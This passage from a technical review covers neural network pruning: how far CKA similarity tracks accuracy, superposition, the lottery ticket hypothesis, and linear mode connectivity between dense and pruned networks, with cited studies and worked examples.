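*The Triangle of Similarity* pruned image classifiers by removing the smallest weights across the whole network, and it describes no retraining. It tested them on 2,000 images from ImageNetV2, a separate test set for networks trained on ImageNet. At 40% sparsity, the classifiers' CKA often stayed above 0.8. The vision transformers still averaged above 0.7 at that sparsity, but their accuracy had dropped sharply. Some layers of Ansuini and colleagues' VGG16 had CKA scores in the same range, yet that network kept its accuracy. A CKA score in the 0.7s is therefore not enough to tell whether a pruned network has kept its accuracy.

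CKA and accuracy fell together as pruning went on. For a single network, a falling CKA is a reasonable sign that accuracy is falling too, but not a measure of how much. Averaging CKA over layers can also hide a large change in one layer.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, found a more extreme case in Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B. They removed layers one at a time, always choosing the layer that changed the direction of its input least, and did not retrain the model. With half the layers removed, accuracy on multiple-choice questions had collapsed, but CKA between the hidden states of the pruned and dense models remained high in nearly all layers.

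Because the pruned model has fewer layers, Shi and colleagues also matched each remaining layer to the dense layer it most resembled. On a set of science questions, the last of the 16 layers left in Llama3-8B most resembled layer 24 of the dense model when they averaged hidden states over the question's tokens. The same layer most resembled layer 9 when they used only the decision token, the position at which the model chooses its answer. In a 100-token question, the decision token makes up 1% of the average, so the averaged states can resemble a late dense layer even when the decision token resembles an early one.

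They then applied the model's output weights to the activations at each layer to see which option it favoured. In the dense Llama3-8B, the correct option overtook the strongest wrong one at about layer 18. In the collapsed models, it stayed behind through the last layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that these models keep the knowledge in their hidden states but can no longer turn it into a decision.

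The decision-token results support the second part of that conclusion. The first part is less certain, because CKA can be high even when pruning changes most of the hidden state. A few activations in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest. For example, a layer could have one unit with a standard deviation of 100 and 1,000 uncorrelated units with a standard deviation of 1. If pruning kept the large unit and replaced all the others with unrelated signals, CKA would be 100⁴ / (100⁴ + 1,000), or about 0.99999. Real large activations may vary less between inputs than this example assumes, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether such activations explain the high scores.

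Similarity at the decision token can also be uninformative about accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the deep layers of the pruned Llama2-7B stayed similar to the dense model's at this token, yet accuracy was at chance. The dense model was already very poor at this test, so similarity to it did not imply good accuracy.

### Low similarity between networks with the same features

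CKA can also err in the other direction. Suppose that a, b, c and d are four uncorrelated features with equal variance, and that three networks store them in the following neurons:

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | CKA with network A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a − b | c − d | 1.00 |
| B | a − c | b − d | 0.50 |
| C | a − b | none | 0.71 |

This is a small case of superposition, with four features in two neurons. If each feature is zero or positive and two features are rarely active together, the sign of a neuron shows which of its features is present. Networks A and B therefore both hold all four features, but their CKA is only 0.50. Network C has lost two of the features but has a higher CKA with A, because it represents the remaining two the same way A does.

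Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive the general rule. They write a layer's activations as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and the columns of A are the directions in which m neurons store them. Let G = AᵀA, so that Gᵢⱼ is the dot product of the directions of features i and j. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, then for networks 1 and 2

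CKA ≈ Σ G₁,ᵢⱼG₂,ᵢⱼ / (√Σ G₁,ᵢⱼ² · √Σ G₂,ᵢⱼ²)

The formula now depends only on the overlaps between the features' directions. If the directions in both networks are random and independent, the numerator averages m²n, in units that cancel. Each of the sums under the square roots averages about mn(m + n), so the score is close to m/(m + n). Two networks that store the same 1,000 features would score about 0.33 with 500 neurons and 0.09 with 100.

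Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched these predictions. The features can be recoverable even when the score is low. If only k of the n features are active at a time, then according to compressed sensing theory, about k ln(n/k) neurons, up to a constant factor, are enough to recover them. With eight active features out of 1,000, that is about 39 neurons, and two such networks would have a CKA of only 0.04.

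Liu and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks that shared between 70% and 100% of their features. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them squeezed the features into fewer neurons. Similarly, network C scores higher than network B in the small example because its packing matches A's more closely.

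Trained networks can differ in this way too, at least when they are small. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random seed. Almost every neuron's mixture of the features that both had learned correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

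Longon and colleagues scored such pairs by matching neurons one to one so that the total correlation was as high as possible. Reordering the neurons does not change this score but rotating the activations can, so it is stricter than CKA. If a neuron represents one feature in one network and its partner mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. When the researchers trained an SAE on each network and matched SAE features instead of neurons, the score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. At 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features, it approached 1. For networks with 8 neurons the score fell, which the researchers attributed to the two networks having learned fewer features in common.

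The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker because nobody knows their true features. Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs of ResNet-50 networks and of vision transformers. SAE features matched better than neurons in both transformer layers they tested and in a deep layer of ResNet-50, but worse in an intermediate one. Liu and colleagues found that SAE features from one vision model usually predicted another model's activations better than the raw activations did. But they had trained each SAE partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, which would favour that result even without superposition.

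Neither study pruned a network. A pruned network starts with the dense network's packing of features, so without retraining the two packings are far from independent. Long retraining gives the surviving weights more opportunity to repack the features, so a low similarity score could reflect a new arrangement of the same features. Ansuini and colleagues' networks had probably not repacked their features from scratch, because CKA in the pruned networks never fell below 0.75, while Liu and colleagues' formula gives at most about 0.5 for independent random packings when there are at least as many features as neurons. But the formula assumes that all features vary equally, and a few strong features that stayed in place could keep CKA high while many weaker ones moved.

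## Lottery tickets: why a small part of a network can be enough

Ansuini and colleagues' VGG16 needed only about 1.5% of its weights for comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10. But sparse networks trained from scratch usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that some sparse networks do train well from the beginning if their weights start at the same random values they had in the original dense network.

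According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a dense network with random initial weights contains a subnetwork that can match the dense network's test accuracy when trained alone from those same weights, in no more training steps. To state this exactly, let θ₀ be the initial weights, and suppose that the dense network reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step j, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m for which the network starting from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches its lowest held-out loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′, such that

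j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ₀|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights the mask keeps and |θ₀| is the number in the dense network. A winning ticket consists of the mask and the initial weights.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin find tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values.
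4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

Each round leaves 80% of the weights it started with, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights remain after n rounds. That is 64% after two rounds, 33% after five, 11% after ten and 3.5% after 15. The resulting ticket contains no trained weights and inherits only the mask from the earlier training. The search saves no computation, because finding a ticket with 11% of the weights takes ten training runs. Pruning in a single round takes less computation and also produces winning tickets, but repeated pruning produces smaller ones.

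Frankle and Carbin first tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with LeNet, a fully connected network of 266,000 weights. They pruned the output layer at half the usual rate, so slightly more than 0.8ⁿ of the weights remained after n rounds.

| Rounds | Weights left (%) | Ticket compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.3 | Learns faster and is more accurate |
| 7 | 21.1 | Reaches its lowest held-out loss 38% earlier |
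| 9 | 13.5 | Has its largest gain in accuracy, just over 0.3 points |
| 15 | 3.6 | Performs about the same |

These results could be due to the mask alone, so Frankle and Carbin tested whether the initial weights also matter. They kept each mask and gave the surviving connections new random weights. With 21% of the weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.51 times as fast as the reinitialised network and was half a percentage point more accurate. The reinitialised networks fell below the dense network's accuracy when 21.1% of the weights were left, and the tickets when 2.9% were left. Both kinds of network classified all the training images correctly with 5% or more of their weights left, so the tickets' advantage was in generalising to new images.

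During the dense network's training, the ticket's weights moved further than the weights that pruning later removed, so they were not simply close to their trained values from the start. Adding random noise half as large as the typical initial weight barely reduced the ticket's accuracy, so the exact initial values were not essential either.

The control gives a less clear result when many weights remain. At 80% sparsity, VGG-19 matched its original accuracy on CIFAR-10 even when trained from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin found that its initial weights mattered only after heavier pruning.

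### Why larger networks need a later starting point

The original procedure did not work on larger networks with their usual training settings. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared both kinds of control with tickets rewound to the very start of training. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network and data | Dense | Ticket | Same mask, new random weights | Random mask |
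|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Only LeNet's ticket matched its dense network. In the other four networks, the original initial weights gave little or no advantage over new ones.

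To find out why, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same examples in different random orders, then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, they called the network stable, meaning that the order of the examples did not affect which region of the loss surface training reached. LeNet was stable from the start. The dense ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of its training, VGG-16 after 1.5%, ResNet-50 after 20% and Inception-v3 after 16%. The sparsest subnetworks matched the dense network's accuracy only when they too were stable.

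Frankle and colleagues solved this by rewinding the surviving weights to their values after k steps of training the dense network, instead of their initial values. With a suitable k, they found matching subnetworks in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 too. A plausible explanation is that a mask reflects the solution that one training run reached. The mask may not suit the next run if the order of the examples can still lead that run towards a different solution. The evidence for this is a correlation between stability and accuracy, so it does not prove that instability causes the failure.

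Rewinding to step k also weakens the original hypothesis. For these larger networks, the experiments show that a briefly trained network contains a trainable subnetwork, and the brief training may have helped make that subnetwork trainable.

Rewinding to the initial weights can still nearly match the dense network's accuracy at moderate sparsity. The 2025 paper *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* reports that a ResNet-18 pruned in one round and reset to its initial weights stayed within one to two points of the dense network's accuracy with up to 70% of its weights removed. The task was ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. The VGG-19 result suggests that, at such sparsities, a network might do as well starting from new random weights.

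### How a mask can make training easier

A good mask reduces the number of weights that training has to determine. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, analysed this for a network with one hidden layer whose training data come from an unknown sparse network. They assumed that the mask keeps every connection that the unknown network uses. The number of examples needed to recover that network then grows in proportion to the average number of connections kept per neuron. If each neuron has 1,000 possible inputs and the mask keeps 100 of them, training needs roughly a tenth as many examples. Such a mask also enlarges the region around the solution in which gradient descent reliably converges.

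This helps explain why the right connections are useful, but not why the original starting weights are. The proof uses a separate method to choose starting weights near the solution, and it takes the correct mask as given.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, looked for the missing part in very small networks. The networks had to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups were on. A neuron can detect one group by responding positively to all four inputs in that group, a pattern they call a code. Other neurons learn codes with one positive and three negative responses, which count as evidence against a detection.

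A neuron's response is a sum over several weights, so removing one weight can change its responses to many inputs at once. Suppose a neuron's responses to two inputs are w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8. The responses are 1.3 and −0.3. Removing w₂ makes both 0.5, so the neuron now responds positively to both inputs without any further training.

Bebchuk and Shavit removed half of the first layer's weights, chosen by their estimated effect on the loss, and reset the rest to their initial values. Of the places where a code eventually formed, 69% in the tickets began with at most one of the four signs wrong, compared with 55% under a random mask. Across all places, the share was 37% for both masks. So the ticket's mask did not create more of these near-codes overall, but left them where training could complete them.

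### Many masks can succeed

The earlier network with two identical units shows how redundancy allows more than one ticket. Suppose the outgoing weights, which need to sum to 1, start at 0.3 and 0.1. Both have the same gradient, so training raises each by 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4. Magnitude pruning keeps the first unit, and retraining moves its weight from its starting value of 0.3 to 1.0. Keeping only the second unit would also work, because retraining would move its weight from 0.1 to 1.0. Either retrained network gives the correct output for every input.

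Larger networks have another source of alternatives, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. A mask that suits the original network will suit the swapped one equally well if its entries are swapped in the same way. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) used this to transfer a mask between networks with different random weights. They trained both dense networks, matched neurons with similar activations across the two, and reordered the mask to follow the matching.

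For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the dense network scored 92.8%. At 90% sparsity, the mask reached 91.2% accuracy with its own early weights and 88.7% with those of the other network. Reordering raised the second figure to 89.4%, which closed just over a quarter of the gap between the two masked results. Reordering helped more in wider networks, whose neurons are easier to match. Part of a ticket's dependence on its initial weights therefore comes from which neuron happens to learn which function.

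Different masks can also come from the same initial weights. Grosse and Backes (*How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, 2020) ran iterative pruning five times from each of five sets of initial weights and let the other sources of randomness vary. The masks overlapped about as much as random ones would. The outputs also differed, so the subnetworks were not exact reorderings of one another. However, Grosse and Backes trained for only 15 epochs and measured the overlaps at sparsities where the small networks had begun to lose accuracy, so not all of these subnetworks were winning tickets.

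More recent work finds that overlap can be higher. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) compared masks from training runs that started from the same initial weights but used different rules to choose training examples. It measured their Jaccard similarity, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Two random masks that each keep 5% of the weights share 0.05² = 0.25% of all weights and together cover 9.75%, so their expected similarity is 0.026. The observed similarity was roughly ten times that. At exactly ten times, each mask would share about 40% of its weights with the other.

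The two results are compatible because the runs in the 2026 experiments shared more of their randomness. Before the rules chose different examples, the runs' masks were identical. Grosse and Backes also found overlaps above chance when they fixed part of the randomness. The initial weights alone do not determine the mask, but runs that share more of their history tend to keep more of the same weights.

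One can also make new masks by altering a successful one. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) took small networks trained on handwritten characters and pruned them in 5,000 steps, finetuning after each. They then swapped the ends of pairs of surviving connections. If neuron A connected to C and B to D, A now connected to D and B to C. This changes the mask but keeps the number of connections each neuron has. The rewired networks could still learn from the dense network's initial weights, while random subnetworks of the same size could not.

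Pesce and colleagues conclude that a large class of subnetworks has similar learning ability. But the rewired networks were similar only to one another and did worse than the original model, so this is not evidence for a large class of winning tickets. The number of connections each neuron has may also matter more for images like those in MNIST. Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's mask with new weights did better there than a random mask, perhaps because only parts of each image are informative. In their convolutional networks, the two did equally well.

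In some networks, even less of the mask needs to stay the same. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tested networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. One control replaced the mask with a random one that kept the same number of weights in each layer. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, its accuracy was comparable to the original tickets', although the tickets were still the best overall. The gap was much larger in a small vision transformer.

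*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) appears to go furthest, but it concerns a different procedure. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 language models further training by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and updated only a random 1% of the weights. They tried 20 different random selections, or masks, and nearly all the resulting models performed at least as well as a model in which every weight could change. The masks overlapped exactly as much as chance predicts, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.005.

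The other 99% of the weights kept their pretrained values and were still used in every computation. The masks therefore identify weights that are enough to adjust the model, but not subnetworks that can run on their own. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that so many masks work because the adjustment needs few independent directions of change. They estimated that one task needed about 44 on a model with 490 million weights. A random 1% of those weights is 4.9 million, which allows many ways to produce the needed directions.

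### Did the ticket do the dense network's work?

Discussions of lottery tickets often conflate three claims: that a sparse solution exists, that it can be trained from early weights, and that it is the part of the dense network that produced its accuracy. Any pruned network that keeps its accuracy is evidence that a sparse solution exists. The reinitialisation control on MNIST and the rewinding experiments on larger networks show that some sparse solutions can be trained from early weights.

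Neither result shows that the ticket performed the dense network's computation. In the two-unit example, the surviving unit can learn the whole task alone, but it carried only 60% of the signal in the dense network. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but they had not tested this. The ticket's weights move more than the others during dense training, but this is weak evidence for the conjecture because magnitude pruning tends to keep weights that have grown.

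A more direct test is to apply the mask to the trained dense network without retraining. In one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs, the dense network scored 97.8%, but only 72.5% when all but the largest 25% of its trained first-layer weights were removed. With the same mask applied to its initial weights, the network scored 85.6% before training and 96.3% afterwards. The ticket could therefore learn the task, but the same connections performed much worse when they kept their values from the trained dense network and the rest were removed.

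The result can be different at lower sparsity. After Wanda removed half of LLaMA-2 70B's weights, the model kept nearly the same accuracy without retraining. But a different half might also have been enough, and the test does not show how much each half contributed to the dense model's computation.

Bebchuk and Shavit also compared the codes directly. At 50% sparsity, tickets rewound to the start averaged 76.7% accuracy, close to the dense networks' 77.1%, but recovered only 53% of the dense networks' codes on the same neurons. Networks with random masks recovered 20% and scored 73.6%. The ticket's mask therefore preserved much of the dense network's arrangement, but the tickets nearly matched the dense networks' accuracy without all of it. Recovery was higher when Bebchuk and Shavit counted a code on any neuron, because retraining had sometimes rebuilt it on a different one.

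## Whether the pruned network is the same solution or a new one

Retraining may return a pruned network to the solution it came from or lead to a different one that works about as well. In the first case, an explanation of how the dense network works is more likely to apply to the pruned one. To tell which has happened, researchers usually check whether the loss stays low between the dense network's weights and the retrained weights.

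### The straight line between two networks

A network with a million weights is a point in a space with a million dimensions. The loss surface gives the loss at every point in that space, and training moves the network downhill on it. A basin is a region of low loss. Researchers usually consider two networks to be in the same basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between them.

A pruned network lies in the same space as its dense parent, because a removed weight is just a weight with the value zero. One can therefore mix the two networks weight by weight. If θ_A and θ_B are their weights, the mixture αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B moves from the second network to the first as α rises from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along the way, measured from the line that joins the two networks' own losses:

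barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

Suppose two networks have losses of 0.20 and 0.30, and averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 0.90. The average of the two original losses is 0.25, so the barrier between the networks is at least 0.65. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is about zero.

Studies define "about zero" differently. Frankle and colleagues measure classification error instead of loss and allow a rise of up to two percentage points. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) allow only a rise smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.1 points for Frankle and colleagues' dense networks on CIFAR-10. So a pair of networks could pass one test and fail the other.

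Two networks with a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path of low loss. Earlier studies found such paths between image classifiers trained from different seeds, and Frankle and colleagues expect them between all the networks they examined.

### Copies trained in different orders

Frankle and colleagues' stability experiment tested linear connectivity by training two copies of a network on the same examples in different orders, then measuring the error along the straight line between their weights. When the copies separated at the very start of training, LeNet's error rose by less than a percentage point along that line, while the larger networks' error rose to the level of random guessing.

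Copies that separated later were linearly connected, but they also had less time to drift apart. To test whether this explained the connection, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 but gave all copies a full training run after they separated. The results were almost the same, so the connection depended on the state of the network when the copies separated and not on how long they trained afterwards.

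Sparse networks became stable sooner than dense ones. ResNet-50's sparsest subnetwork that could still reach full accuracy was stable from epoch 5, while the dense network was stable from epoch 18. For Inception-v3, the figures were epochs 6 and 28.

A subnetwork's stability is linked to its accuracy only over a range of sparsities. With more than 80% of its weights left, ResNet-20 matched the dense network's accuracy even with a random mask. Stability and full accuracy occurred together only when between about 51% and 13% of the weights remained. Below 13%, none of the rewinding points that Frankle and colleagues tried gave full accuracy.

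In each of these comparisons, either both copies were dense or both had the same mask. The comparisons therefore show when a training run has settled on a basin, but not whether a pruned network ends up in the same basin as its dense parent.

### Tickets that relearn an earlier solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) asked in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* why winning tickets train well when most sparse networks do not. They first checked whether the tickets had larger gradients at the start of training, which would mean faster early progress. The tickets' gradients were no larger, so the researchers then examined the solutions that training reached.

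Gradual pruning during training on ImageNet removed 80% of a ResNet-50's weights, leaving a trained sparse network called the pruning solution. Rewinding the surviving weights to an early point in the dense network's training produced a ticket, which was then retrained. The dense network classified 76.75% of test images correctly and the ticket 75.75%, while sparse networks trained from random weights reached about 70.6%.

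In a separate set of runs, Evci and colleagues compared several sparse networks with the pruning solution, which had an accuracy of 75.60%. Distance here means the straight-line distance between the networks' weights.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Distance from pruning solution | Answers that differ from it (%) | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 75.73 | 39 | 9.4 | no |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.16 | 216 | 20.3 | yes |
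| Pruned from other dense networks | 75.65 | – | 16.2 | – |

The ticket ended more than five times closer to the pruning solution than the networks with new random weights did, and no barrier separated it from the pruning solution. Its answers were also more similar to the pruning solution's than those of equally accurate networks pruned from other dense networks. The ticket and the pruning solution still disagreed on 9.4% of images, but two retrainings of the same ticket disagreed with each other on 8.9%, so most of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

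Averaging the predictions of several networks helps only if the networks make different errors. Averaging the predictions of five tickets raised accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with about 2.2 points for five networks pruned from separate dense networks.

Evci and colleagues conclude that a ticket succeeds because it relearns the pruning solution. That solution is itself a sparse network, with 80% of the dense network's weights removed and accuracy about a point lower. The experiment shows that retraining can lead back to this earlier sparse network, but it doesn't show how much the sparse network had in common with the dense one.

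The similarity could also be a side effect of stable training and not the reason for the ticket's success. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, tested this by preventing the network from returning. They pruned ResNet-20 over many rounds and added a penalty to the loss in each round:

penalty = (λ / n) Σ cos²(θ, θᵣ)

Here θ is the current set of weights, the sum runs over the solutions θᵣ from the n earlier rounds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is computed using only the weights that the current mask keeps. It is 1 or −1 when two sets of weights lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles, so the penalty pushes the network away from every earlier solution.

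With the penalty, the tickets did no better than networks with the same masks and new random weights. The penalty had no noticeable effect on those control networks, so it did not simply make training harder. Maene and colleagues also reversed the sign of λ, which pulled the network towards the earlier solutions, in a setting where iterative pruning normally fails because training is unstable. Pruning then produced winning tickets, although they did not perform as well as those from rewinding.

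In another version, the penalty covered only the most recent solution. The network returned to the solution from the round before, and pruning could still find tickets. Together, these interventions are much stronger evidence for relearning than similarity alone. They do not show that a ticket must return to exactly the same solution, because the penalty also excludes other solutions in roughly the same direction.

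### Where the pruned network leaves the dense one

Paul and colleagues compared networks from different rounds of iterative pruning, starting with the dense network. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and rewound the weights to an early point in training. As long as the sparse networks matched the dense network's accuracy, each was linearly connected to the next. At the first sparsity where accuracy fell short, the network was no longer linearly connected to the one before it.

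On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, however, a small barrier separated the dense network from the first pruned one. The connected chain reached back to the dense network only on CIFAR-10. By this test, the sparse networks on the two harder tasks belong to a new solution, even though they were as accurate as the dense network.

Paul and colleagues attribute the barrier to the rewinding point, which came late enough for the sparse networks to be stable but too early for the dense one. To test this, they shifted the rewound dense weights in a random direction, by the same distance as the first mask would move them, and trained all the weights again. The retrained network was not linearly connected to the original dense network either, and the barrier between them was much larger than the one after pruning. Rewinding to a later point made the barrier after pruning smaller.

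Two dense copies trained from that rewinding point would not have been linearly connected either, even if they differed only in the order of their training examples. The barrier is therefore poor evidence that pruning changed the solution, since retraining the dense network from the same point would probably have produced a barrier too. A finetuned dense control is meant to prevent this confusion between the effects of pruning and retraining.

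The first pruned network can reach full accuracy in a different basin because it still has 80% of its weights, and good solutions are plentiful at that size. Good solutions are much rarer in later rounds, and a network that does not return to the previous basin is unlikely to reach an equally good one.

A chain of connected networks can also end far from where it started. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found barriers between the earliest and latest matching sparse networks, although each network was connected to the next. For example, a network with two weights, x and y, might have the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. Two points on the circle that are 10 degrees apart have a barrier of less than 0.0001 between them. After nine such steps, the network has moved 90 degrees, and the barrier between the first and last points is 0.25. Someone who compares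 only networks from neighbouring pruning rounds could miss this drift.

The shape of the basin also limits how much one can prune at once. In early rounds, simply deleting the smallest 20% of the weights left the network in the low-loss region connected to the previous solution. In later rounds, the deletion took it out of this region and retraining brought it back. Paul and colleagues estimate that a mask can still contain a solution in the old basin only if the share f of the remaining weights that it removes satisfies

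f < (1/D) Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²), where rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

D is the number of weights before the cut, and R is the distance that the cut moves the network. The value rᵢ is how far the network can move in direction i before the loss rises by a tolerated amount ε, and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. If every rᵢ is half of R, the limit is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If the basin is narrower and every rᵢ is a third of R, the limit is 10%.

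The formula treats the basin as a simple bowl and the mask as random. It predicted well how much random pruning the networks could withstand. Magnitude pruning could remove somewhat more weights, because small weights tend to lie in directions where the loss is flat. The basins became narrower with each round of pruning, which helps explain why pruning in small steps reaches higher sparsities than pruning all at once.

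Maene and colleagues found a similar pattern with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Using 2,048 examples per step instead of the usual 128 made training stable enough to rewind the weights all the way to their initial values. Networks from successive rounds were linearly connected at medium sparsity, but barriers separated them at very low and very high sparsity. The angles between their weights were still much smaller than between networks with new random weights. Maene and colleagues therefore describe the retrained networks as reaching the same region, though not always the same basin.

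With the usual 128 examples per step, the weights after each round were almost at right angles to those from the round before. These networks started over each time and did no better than networks with new random weights. Whether a pruned network keeps its parent's solution thus depends on how stable the retraining is, as well as on how many weights were removed.

### A barrier between identical functions

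Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a high barrier between them. Take a network with two hidden units whose input weights are 1 and −1 and whose output weights are also 1 and −1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. If the two units swap places and keep their connections, the input weights become −1 and 1, and so do the output weights. The network still outputs x for every input x, and each unit does the same job in a different position.

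Halfway between these networks, every weight is the average of 1 and −1, so all four weights are zero and the output is zero for every input. If the loss is the squared error and x² averages 1, the loss rises from 0 at both ends to 1 in the middle. This barrier exists only because the two networks number their units differently. An explanation of the first network would also be true of the second after swapping the unit labels.

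A layer with n hidden neurons has n! orderings that give the same outputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that such symmetries can make functionally similar models look misaligned in weight space. A barrier between independently trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they are different solutions until one has tried to match their neurons. This problem is less likely between a pruned network and its parent because pruning leaves the surviving neurons in place, but long retraining could still move a function from one neuron to another.

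*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) tests how far reordering neurons can lower the error barrier. The researchers trained pairs of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then reordered the neurons of one network to best match the other's weights or activations. The barrier fell from about 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8. They call such networks "essentially" connected, although networks with a barrier of even 3 points would fail Frankle and colleagues' test.

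Sharma and colleagues then pruned both networks over many rounds, keeping the reordering they had found for the dense pair. The same reordering also lowered the barriers between the sparse pairs, and did so better than one computed from the sparse weights. If pruning had rearranged the neurons' roles independently in each network, the original reordering should have stopped working. The result suggests that many neurons kept their roles, or at least that their roles changed in similar ways in both networks.

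The masks also transferred between networks. Sharma and colleagues took the mask from one network, applied it to the reordered second network, rewound the weights and retrained. The second network matched the dense accuracy after the equivalent of 12 pruning rounds, with about 7% of its weights left. Without reordering, the transferred mask failed at every sparsity. Adnan and colleagues had less success with ResNet-20, where reordering closed only about a quarter of the gap.

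Reordering neurons has not brought all networks into one basin. Sharma and colleagues matched two networks separately to a third, then measured the barrier between the first two. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it remained much higher than when the two were matched directly. The matching methods are approximate, so a barrier may remain only because the method missed a better ordering.

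Linear connectivity, the absence of a barrier between the dense and pruned networks, does not show that each component contributes the same amount in both. The earlier network with two identical units is linearly connected to its pruned and retrained version, but the remaining unit now contributes as much as both units did before.

Shared training also makes a low barrier less informative. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity is common when two models share the early part of their training or when researchers have aligned their neurons. A pruned network that recovers from its parent's final weights shares all of its parent's training. After brief recovery training, we would expect low loss between the two networks even if some parts of the pruned network now perform functions that other parts performed before.

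### Do disconnected networks use different cues?

A barrier between two networks would matter more for interpretation if it indicated that they rely on different properties of the input. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for this in BERT, a language model from 2018. They compared copies finetuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier.

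The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences. Juneja and colleagues investigated how the copies reached their answers by using a diagnostic set on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat" share their main words, but the second does not follow from the first. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly classify the second as following from the first.

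The five copies that did best on such pairs were linearly connected to one another, and so were the five that did worst. Loss barriers separated the two groups, even though the researchers measured the loss on ordinary sentences. Among all the copies, they found two clusters, one that seemed to use sentence structure and a smaller one that treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A model's cluster predicted its performance on the diagnostic set much better than the sharpness of the loss around the model did. Models that identified duplicate questions divided in a similar way.

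Copies in the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, while some near the edge of the word-based cluster moved to the other. The division was a matter of degree, and the clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary test performance. Swapped neurons probably don't explain the barriers, since every copy began with the same pretrained neurons. The study suggests that when a language model is pruned and then finetuned, the result may end up in a different basin from other models that started from the same weights.

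*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons, they must be mechanistically different. The paper calls two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. For instance, a network that ignores the background of a photograph is mechanistically different from one that depends on it.

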